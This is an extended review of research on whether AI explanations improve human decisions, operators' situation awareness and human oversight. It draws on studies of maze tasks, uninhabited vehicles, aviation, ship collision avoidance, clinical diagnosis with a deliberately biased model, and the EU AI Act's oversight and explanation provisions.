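Their main example is a maze. Suppose that each of 100 mazes has four exits, only one of which can be reached. A person working alone finds the right exit in 80 of them, and the AI in 70. If the AI only names an exit, she can't tell its 70 right answers from its 30 wrong ones without solving the maze herself. If it also draws its route, she can follow the line, and if it never crosses a wall, the answer must be right. She confirms 70 answers this way and solves the other 30 mazes herself. At her usual rate she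 gets 24 of those right, for a total of 94, compared with 80 on her own, even though the AI is worse at mazes than she is.

An explanation can't confirm that a system is right about a loan, because the outcome is still in the future. A loan officer may learn that income added 2 points to an applicant's score and that a missed payment took off 1.5. She can check the sum, but that doesn't tell her whether the applicant will default. At best, she may notice that the system relied on something absurd.

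On this account, the route through the maze is useful however the AI found it, so Fok and Weld conclude that an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant to decisions of this kind. They don't extend the argument to developers looking for faults in a model, for whom its actual reasoning matters.

In support, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, for example by showing a route through a maze or a passage that answers a trivia question, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In the other 24, which include professional tasks such as detecting fraud and treating sepsis, the explanation did not let people check the answer, and it did not clearly produce this benefit in any of them. In three of the 24, the person and AI together did beat either alone, but they also did so without explanations.

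The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld already knew the experiments' results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. They decided that Bansal and colleagues' written arguments about LSAT questions did not. Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from a language model's arguments about the same kind of question. Perhaps the language model's arguments were easier to check against the text, but then it is hard to tell in advance which explanations will allow checking.

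Explanations that nobody can check may still help people more than advice alone. Highlighted words can't prove that a hotel review is fake, yet they improved people's accuracy in an experiment that Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed. Without highlights, people had achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that the reviews' contents made possible. Senoner and colleagues' heatmaps fit the theory better. Radiologists gained less from them than workers looking for missing components, who can usually see whether a part is there once they know where to look. A radiologist may look at a shadow on an X-ray and still be unsure what it is.

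### The cost of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) describe people as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit. On this view, people who accept wrong advice may have sensibly decided that checking wasn't worth the effort.

Suppose someone earns 20 cents for each maze she gets right, and the AI is wrong about one maze in five, so correcting its mistakes is worth an average of 4 cents per maze. She values her time at 1 cent per ten seconds.

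| What she does | Average cost per maze | Worth it for 4 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| Solves every maze herself (60 seconds each) | 6 cents | No |
| Follows the AI's route (10 seconds), and solves the maze only if the route fails | 2.2 cents | Yes |

Without the route, she does best to accept every answer, but with it, checking is worth her time and she catches the AI's mistakes. If the mazes were so easy that she could solve one in ten seconds, she would solve them herself anyway, and the route would make no difference. If she earned 50 cents for each maze, correcting mistakes would be worth 10 cents per maze on average, so she would solve them all even without the route. Having the route would then save her time but not make her more accurate. On this account, explanations reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is quick to check, and the stakes are high enough to justify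 a quick check but not doing the whole task.

This may explain why the written reasons about praise did so little. People took about 7 seconds to judge a reply without AI help, and 10 to 12 seconds when they also had the AI's answer and reasons to read. An explanation can't reduce the work of checking an answer if reading it takes longer than doing the task. Participants also lost little when they made mistakes, so they had little to gain from the extra effort.

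### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt the habit of accepting an answer at once. One required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) reports that people followed wrong advice slightly less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but that their overall performance didn't improve significantly. Participants also liked these designs least.

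Thinking first can also make people keep their own answers when the AI is right. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, participants answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, and the more confident they were, the less likely they were to switch to it. Their final answers were correct 49% of the time, even though the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

Miller would go further and often remove the recommendation. He compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an opinion and then defends it, while Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and offers evidence for and against it. Most decision aids resemble Bluster. Miller argues that they fix people's attention on one option and give no help to those who disagree. Under his alternative, "evaluative AI", a lender's software would list the applicant's good income as a reason to approve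 the loan and her missed payment as a reason to refuse it, without recommending either. The officer could then ask for the evidence on another option, such as a smaller loan.

Miller bases evaluative AI on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence that supports or undermines each one. Ordinary explanations instead address why the AI gave its answer. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider, so it would not suit a worker with ten seconds per circuit board.

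When Miller described the two friends at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. That preference is weak evidence about which friend would lead to better decisions, especially since people disliked the forcing designs that made them more careful. Bansal and colleagues had already tested a similar idea by highlighting the words for and against the AI's answer. Their pilot study suggested that people followed fewer wrong answers with this display than with one-sided highlights, but accuracy in the main experiments was no better than with the confidence figure alone. The AI still recommended an answer in those experiments, so they didn't fully test Miller's proposal. The pooled results also suggest that most of the benefit of AI advice comes from the recommendation, so Miller's tools would have to make up for often withholding it.

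Vaccaro and colleagues suggest dividing the work instead, so that people and AI each do the parts they are better at. Only three of the 106 experiments in their 2024 analysis had tried this. Their 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI split a task, but again did not show that the split caused them.

Cohen and colleagues estimated how accuracy on their visual puzzles might change if people answered some puzzles and the AI answered the rest. They took the answers of people who had seen the AI's probability for each option, and substituted the AI's answer wherever its first choice was far more probable than its second. This raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, a larger gain than any explanation produced on those puzzles. The estimate reuses existing answers, so it still needs a test with new participants.

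## Do explanations keep operators aware of what is going on?

Explanations are supposed to help people who supervise drones or ships maintain situation awareness, so that they notice when something is going wrong and can step in. The situation can change while these operators read an explanation, whereas people who judge loan applications or X-rays can take one case at a time, and the case stays the same as they read.

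### Three levels and a blank screen

The most widely used definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who divided it into three levels in 1995. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the example of a military pilot who perceives three enemy aircraft flying close together (level 1), comprehends what their position implies about their objective (level 2), and projects how likely they are to attack (level 3). The later levels depend on the earlier ones, so a pilot who overlooks one of the aircraft may also misjudge what the others are doing.

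Endsley also devised the standard test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Operators work in a simulator that freezes and blanks its display at random moments. They then answer factual questions about the situation, and researchers check their answers against the simulator's records. Self-ratings are less reliable because people who have missed something usually don't know it.

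The freeze test also depends on memory. An operator who can look up a fuel level at any time has little reason to memorise it, but the screen is blank during the test, which doesn't measure whether the operator knows where to look.

### What a display should show

Researchers who study operators usually use the term "automation transparency" for how much a display shows about what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Transparency includes both explanations and plain status information.

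*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) turns Endsley's levels into requirements for explanations. In its example, a rover searches for water on another planet while an engineer monitors the vehicle and a scientist monitors its research. The table lists the questions Sanneman and Shah suggest asking the engineer in a freeze test.

| Level | Question for the engineer | What an explanation should provide |
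|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the battery level? | What the system is doing or has decided |
| Comprehension | How much power does the rover need to reach the next site? | Why, and how this serves the system's goals |
| Projection | Is there enough power to get there and do the scientific work? | What the system will do next, or would do if something changed |

Most of the explanations covered so far belong to the second level. Sanneman and Shah place LIME and saliency maps there because these methods indicate which inputs mattered to an output. Counterfactual explanations belong to the third level. A skilled engineer could sometimes work out third-level information from second-level information, but may not have time to do so during a mission.

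Sanneman and Shah decide what to display by starting with each person's goals, listing the decisions those goals require, and then listing the information each decision needs. The engineer and the scientist would therefore see different information. Any extra information adds to their workload, the mental effort a task demands compared with what the person has available. An operator who is already busy may miss an explanation, or read it and miss something else.

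*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) instead sorts information about the system into three levels. The first covers the system's status, goals and proposed actions, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are. Bhaskara notes that an operator in a hurry may need only the first and third levels, to know what the system proposes and what it expects to happen if it goes ahead. Most explainable AI provides the second level, which that operator can do without.

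### Watching a robot and building with one

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested explanations in the video game Minecraft. A person and a computer-controlled robot had to build a house from 89 pieces. The robot could fetch materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could put them together. The person couldn't message the robot, but could always see the game from the robot's point of view.

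The robot used one small decision tree to guess what the person was doing and another to choose its own next job based on that guess. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a short status message giving the trees' current results, and the full trees with the active branches highlighted.

Freezing the game would have disrupted the building task, so the study measured awareness and performance in separate experiments. In the first, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The game stopped every two minutes for multiple-choice questions, three on each level of awareness.

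| Compared with no explanation | Status message | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | No clear change | No clear change |
| Comprehension | Better | Better |
| Projection | No clear change | Better |

Viewers could already see what both players were doing, which is probably why perception didn't improve. The projection questions included ones about what the robot would do in different circumstances, which viewers could answer by following another branch of a tree. The result therefore shows that viewers could read and remember the trees, at least when they had nothing else to do.

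In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house themselves. Each built it once alone and then three times with the robot, once with each display. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, though all three had the same programming. The players' times when building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided them into 13 novices and 17 experts.

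Half of the players saw only the tree used to choose the robot's jobs, while the other half also saw the tree used to guess what the players were doing. Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation or with the trees. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and those who saw both trees were slower than those who saw only one.

Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate what a cooperative robot would do, so the explanations took up their attention and gave them little useful information. Novices had more to learn from a short message, but the trees may have taken them too long to read. This is plausible, but the groups were small and the researchers separated experts from novices only after seeing the players' times, so the pattern needs confirming with more people.

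The second experiment also didn't measure awareness, so it can't show that better awareness made novices faster. In the first experiment, only the trees improved projection. If the novices' problem had been poor projection, the trees should have helped them at least as much as the status messages did.

Overall, players rated the robot as more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed its decision trees. But the trees didn't help novices, and explanations slowed experts down.

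### Choosing uninhabited vehicles

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The students had to consider how soon each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use. These factors varied in importance between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the figures. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept its advice or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they had been right.

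For half the missions, the display showed only how much importance the program gave each factor. For the other half, it also marked which vehicle the program rated better on each factor and graphed the program's calculations and the conditions they included. When the program gave wrong advice, it had left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and a student could find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

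With the fuller display, students accepted right advice more often, made correct decisions faster and reported slightly less workload. But they did not reject wrong advice more often, even though each mistake was visible on the screen.

Transparency made the students more inclined to agree with the program, so Tatasciore and colleagues warn that it may lead people to over-rely on wrong advice. But the extra agreement in this experiment came from accepting more right advice. A 2021 experiment they cite is better evidence for the warning, because transparency there made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

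About half of the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant 90% or 60%. They followed its advice more when it was highly confident and less when it was only somewhat confident, but their decisions were no better overall. Advice that is right 60% of the time is still usually right, so when students became warier of it, they rejected good advice as well as bad.

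This study didn't measure situation awareness. Each mission also stayed the same while the student considered it, so the task was more like judging a loan application than flying an aircraft.

### Four tasks at once

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested 24 US Army aviators on a simple cockpit simulator. The aviators had to switch off warning lights within five seconds, retune a radio when they heard their callsign, keep a drifting circle on target and manage the fuel in two tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from what the tasks required at each moment. When the estimate rose too high, automation could take over one of the tasks, and when it fell too low, the aviator could take the task back.

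In some sessions the automation took over and returned tasks by itself, while in others it made suggestions and the aviator decided. In half of the sessions of each kind, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds that triggered these changes. Each aviator completed a ten-minute session, including freeze tests, with each of the four combinations.

Vogl and colleagues report averages that contradict most of the findings in their summary. In the summary, they write that the panel increased workload, made the aviators worse at multitasking and at monitoring the lights, and reduced their comprehension and projection. They recommend hiding the panel by default during demanding flights.

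| | Hidden panel, system decides | Hidden panel, aviator decides | Visible panel, system decides | Visible panel, aviator decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
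| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

With the panel visible, comprehension was lower but projection was much higher. Self-rated workload hardly changed. Of the ten measures that Vogl and colleagues combined to assess workload, only multitasking efficiency and the score for warning lights differed significantly between the two displays, and both were much better with the panel.

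The most likely explanation is that Vogl and colleagues mixed up the signs of some scores. They reversed the performance scores so that a higher number would mean more workload, but they seem to have read some of the reversed scores as if higher still meant better. They also found a formula that distinguished the two displays by the aviators' awareness scores. Sessions with the hidden panel scored higher on this formula, and projection had a negative weight in it, which fits the table and contradicts the summary.

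If the table is right, the panel improved projection but somewhat reduced comprehension. Comprehension fell mostly in sessions where the automation acted by itself. It depended more on whether the aviator or the system decided than on the panel. This is unsurprising, because one of the comprehension questions was which tasks the automation had recently taken over, and people are more likely to remember changes they made themselves.

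The gain in projection may also be less impressive than it looks. One projection question was how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. The panel included a moving graph of workload over time, which might have helped aviators track the time without showing them what the automation would do.

The aviators also rated their own awareness after each session. These ratings didn't differ significantly between the displays, even though the freeze test found large differences.

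### Why the results might differ

The two studies conflict less in these figures than in their summaries. Transparency still helped the students more consistently than it helped the aviators, and there are several possible reasons.

The students had one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision, while the aviators had four tasks and five seconds to respond to a light. These differences may not explain much, because transparency improved people's use of advice in two earlier vehicle experiments by the same research group, one on the effects of additional tasks and the other on time pressure. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite studies of experts in more realistic settings, including nuclear power plants and ships, whose results generally favour transparency.

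The content of the displays probably matters more. The students' graph did part of the work of choosing a vehicle, so reading it could save them time. The aviators' panel described when the automation would take over a task, not which light to switch off or how to retune the radio, and they had to turn their attention away from these tasks to read it. To test this account of the difference against the others, researchers would have to give both kinds of information to the same operators, under light and heavy workloads.

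### What the wider evidence shows

The first experiments had mixed results. Bhaskara reviewed five of them in 2017. In one, operators correctly accepted a system's plans for uninhabited vehicles 87% of the time when it gave its reasons, 11 percentage points more than when it did not. Adding information about uncertainty increased the rate by only 2 points. In two other experiments, some of the additional information made performance worse.

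Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness. In it, operators watched a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers, and their awareness improved when the display included the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes. The improvement disappeared when the display also included the robot's uncertainty. Bhaskara concluded that too much information may overwhelm operators, though nobody yet knew how much was too much.

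Chen, Barnes and colleagues were more positive, writing that operators' performance consistently improved as systems became more transparent in experiments based on their own transparency model. In a later systematic review of 17 controlled experiments, transparency also seemed to improve awareness and performance without adding to workload when people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the extra information fitted into the main display.

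A trend across studies doesn't show how large the average effect is. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and some displays could help while others distract, which the average would hide.

Even a display that improves awareness may not improve performance by much. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found that operators with better awareness tended to perform better, but the association was only moderate. Skill may explain part of it, since skilled operators are better at both. An operator can also understand a situation and still react too slowly or have no good option left.

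### Mariners and air traffic controllers

In two small studies from 2026, professionals judged explanations meant for use in their own work. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced mariners a system that steers a ship away from collisions. The system gives each possible course penalties for collision risk, departure from the planned route and other factors, then chooses the course with the lowest total. To explain its choice, it compares that course with an alternative and reports the factor on which the chosen course is most clearly better.

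Suppose a turn has a penalty of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the planned route, while staying on the route has penalties of 9 and 0. The system chooses the turn because its total is 5 rather than 9, and the explanation given is that the turn keeps the ship further from the other vessel. By design, the explanation leaves out any penalty that is higher for the chosen course, which here is the one for leaving the route. The mariner can see the change of course on the map, but has to weigh this disadvantage without the system's help.

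The mariners generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system, but were less sure they contained enough information to make a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations increased workload. One mariner gave them little attention in a simple encounter because the ship's path on the map was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on request.

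In one encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four mariners rejected the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a different one, which the system could not do. The experiment exposed this limitation, but it was not designed to show whether explanations improve awareness or performance, because it had no comparison without explanations and the mariners could pause and rewind the videos.

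In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers think aloud while two programs directed simulated aircraft. When a program gave an instruction, the display highlighted the other aircraft it had taken into account. This helped controllers diagnose why one program, Hawk, was too cautious. They noticed that it was allowing for a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, which the controllers considered trivial.

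They could not work out the reason for another of Hawk's decisions, which was to keep steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have allowed to resume its own navigation. The second program, Falcon, also displayed its complete plans for every aircraft. Controllers appreciated seeing the plans, but one said there was "a lot to interpret".

Thinking aloud can reveal how controllers use such information and what confuses them. Four mariners are enough to discover that a system lacks a way to contact other ships. But these controllers were only observing. To find out whether Falcon's plans help or distract a controller responsible for the traffic, researchers would need to run the same simulated traffic with and without the plans, and include a freeze test.

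## Do explanations let people oversee an AI system?

A controller who can see a program's plans may know that it is about to make a mistake, but that is little use if she can't stop it. Explanations can therefore supply only part of what human oversight requires.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

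| Condition | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She can't tell a wrong score from a right one |
| Self-control | She can decide what to do and follow through | Watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that her mind wanders |
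| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | A racist who oversees university admissions overrides high rankings for people of colour |

On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. A loan officer who can't overturn a score, or can't tell that it is wrong, is not responsible for it, even if her job title is "overseer".

Explanations mainly affect epistemic access, which is the only condition for oversight that Sterz and colleagues expect explainable AI to improve directly. They list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, including training, exhaustion and time pressure.

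Requiring overseers to explain their overrides can weaken oversight. If an officer must file a report whenever she overrides the system, and she suspects a score is wrong but can't say exactly why, she may accept it.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include credit assessment, employment, education and law enforcement. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, the overseer must be able to:

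- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults,
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system safely.

This list doesn't explicitly require an explanation of every output. It mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as something to take into account when interpreting the output. Sterz and colleagues add that the list omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may also need to understand. If an officer doesn't know that "income" means income before tax, for example, she could misread a score even with a perfect explanation of how the system calculated it.

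The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the trade body Leaseurope, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

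Article 86 gives people the right to ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in it. The right applies when the organisation used certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

This right appears to apply already, though its starting date is less clear. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes the postponement as covering the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. The right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026. But a lender might dispute that the right applies yet, because the rules on which systems count as high-risk are in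 one of the postponed sections.

People can already use the EU's older data protection law to seek an explanation of an automated decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

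The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but it doesn't have to disclose its algorithm. If it claims the information is a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The judgment suggests a company might tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

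Such rights can make up for some failures of oversight. A refused applicant may see that the lender's records wrongly list a payment as missed, an error the loan officer had no reason to suspect. But she sees only her own case, and only after the decision.

### Hits and false alarms

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. Rejecting a bad output is a hit, and rejecting a good one is a false alarm. How often an overseer does each depends on her sensitivity, which is how well she can tell bad outputs from good ones, and on her response bias, which is how much evidence she needs before she rejects an output.

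The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. An overseer who can't tell good outputs from bad ones rejects both equally often, and her d′ is 0.

Suppose an AI system scores 1,000 loan applications. The officer who oversees it catches 80% of the bad scores and objects to 10% of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. The value of her objections depends on how many of the scores are bad.

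| Bad scores in 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

She is equally good at her job in every row. But if each objection takes 15 minutes to investigate, in the last row she spends about 27 hours correcting eight scores. She or her manager will probably decide that she should object only when she has stronger evidence. If she cuts her false-alarm rate to 1% without getting better at telling bad scores from good ones, her hit rate drops to 42%, so she raises about 10 false alarms and catches only 4 of the 10 bad scores.

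To catch 8 with so few false alarms, she would need a d′ of about 3.2. An explanation could help her reach that if it made bad scores look different from good ones. If it only made her more or less suspicious, she would make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other.

The earlier example of the loan officer who judged 100 past applicants shows the difference. With explanations, she rejected 4 of the AI's 20 wrong answers instead of 10, and 4 of its 80 right answers instead of 12. Her d′ fell only from 1.0 to 0.8, so she caught fewer mistakes mostly because she now needed much more evidence before disagreeing with the AI.

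*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) experimentally compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people evaluate hypotheses themselves. It measured sensitivity (how well people can tell when "yes" is the right answer) separately from response bias (how readily they say yes). Recommendations made people readier to say yes but no more sensitive. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but they did not differ in how much evidence they required, so their expertise didn't protect them from this shift.

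Rare errors also make it harder to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues note that when a system is usually right, people can rationally turn to other tasks, and a long run without trouble can make them careless. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods. In many experiments on explanations, the AI is wrong in a fifth to a half of cases, so participants may be more alert than an overseer who sees one error a week.

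Signal detection also applies to unfair outputs, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Without one, nobody can say whether an objection is a hit or a false alarm.

### Biased advice in a hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test of whether explanations help people catch a faulty system. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause.

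Each clinician first judged two patients without AI, then six with it. The AI predictions came from a sound model for three of the six patients and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. One biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that the model had relied on. These heatmaps could expose the bias by highlighting something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

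Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0% of the diagnoses right. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| AI's predictions | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Sound model with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

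The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy far more than the sound model raised it. Random guesses about whether each condition was present would be right half the time, so clinicians using the biased model lost about half of their advantage over guessing.

Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost. The interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the gain could be due to chance, or the true benefit could be as large as 7 points. Even with heatmaps, clinicians clearly did worse than they had without AI. The heatmaps also seem to have helped about as much with the sound model (1.5 points) as with the biased one. If they had exposed the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased model.

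In Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring, an overseer needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. This suggests that the heatmaps failed at the last two steps. They supplied a clue, but a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone has little to do with pneumonia, and conclude that she should ignore the prediction. A sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age would have required much less interpretation, but the experiment didn't test one.

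Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions. A clinician who used the same model for months might notice that it diagnosed pneumonia in almost every elderly patient. But she would have less time for each patient than people answering a survey, and faults might appear in far fewer than half of her cases.

### Hiding the wrong predictions

A later paper by the same group, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), tested a different remedy with 259 clinicians and the same kind of patients. Some clinicians saw all of a model's predictions, including wrong ones. For others, the system withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". It also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, because no real system could identify its mistakes perfectly. The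 table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions again made clinicians less accurate, this time without any deliberate bias. Withholding those predictions stopped the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they had without AI. Perhaps they took a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one.

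The experiment is relevant to how much explanations could achieve, although it did not test them. An explanation is supposed to help clinicians disregard a wrong prediction. Here clinicians saw none of the wrong predictions, and they may still have made worse decisions than they would have without AI, although the remaining gap of 7 points was not statistically significant. The 78 clinicians who had used decision aids at work did recover fully, which suggests that experience helps. But they were also more likely to be physicians, so their training may explain the difference.

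### Other attempts to help people catch errors

Smaller medical studies have also found little benefit from image explanations. In one, described in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the scan had influenced those predictions. The last increase was not statistically significant. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they don't show whether the explanations helped the surgeons catch more of its errors.

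*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* examined wrong predictions separately. Clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, and the AI's mistakes either misled them or had no significant effect, with similar trends with or without explanations. When predictions came with explanations, clinicians' confidence fell slightly more after wrong ones and rose slightly more after right ones. Useful explanations should have this effect, but the differences were too uncertain to rely on.

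Some explanations may fail because people don't read them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants in its experiment did not look at every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people using AI to help them report illegal online content, found a more encouraging result. It compared conventional explanations with Miller's evaluative AI, which offers evidence for and against the options. When the AI made a mistake, people's accuracy fell less with evaluative AI, especially when the AI's answer was nearly right. But when the AI applied the rules too broadly, the study found no evidence that evaluative AI stopped people from recommending excessive penalties. A design can therefore help with one kind of error and not another, so a single figure for "errors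 caught" may hide the most important failures.

Explanations aimed specifically at unfairness have also had mixed results. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a parole experiment with 48 people in which these explanations made decisions fairer but did not significantly reduce automation bias.

### A false sense of security

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 such policies from around the world and argued that they all rely on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If people can't, the policies fail to prevent harm, make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and let the agencies that buy these systems and the companies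 that sell them blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

In an interview reported by Hindi (2025), Green added that overseers often must review many cases in little time. Sterz and colleagues also find it ironic that organisations often adopt an AI system because they expect it to decide better than people do, then ask the same people to correct it.

The EU's data protection supervisor partly agrees, warning that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, and that organisations shouldn't use that person to deflect accountability (EDPS, 2025).

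Explanations could worsen the problem Green describes. A bank that gives its officers an explanation with every score can argue that they had all they needed to catch a mistake. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians had explanations that pointed to the fault, but most of the harm remained. Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, an overseer who can't use an explanation still lacks epistemic access, and it would be wrong to hold her responsible.

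Defenders of oversight reply that it sometimes works. Sterz and colleagues cite a 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova of a US child welfare hotline, whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when overriding one required a supervisor's approval. They were doing their real jobs and had no explanations of the scores, but they probably relied on other information they had about the families. The study is evidence against the claim that people can't oversee algorithms at all, but it also suggests that independent information may help overseers more than explanations do.

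Article 14 also treats oversight as one of several safeguards. Langer, Lazar and Baum quote its aim of reducing risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. This weakens Green's objection if regulators enforce those requirements, but not if they accept an overseer in place of a sound system.

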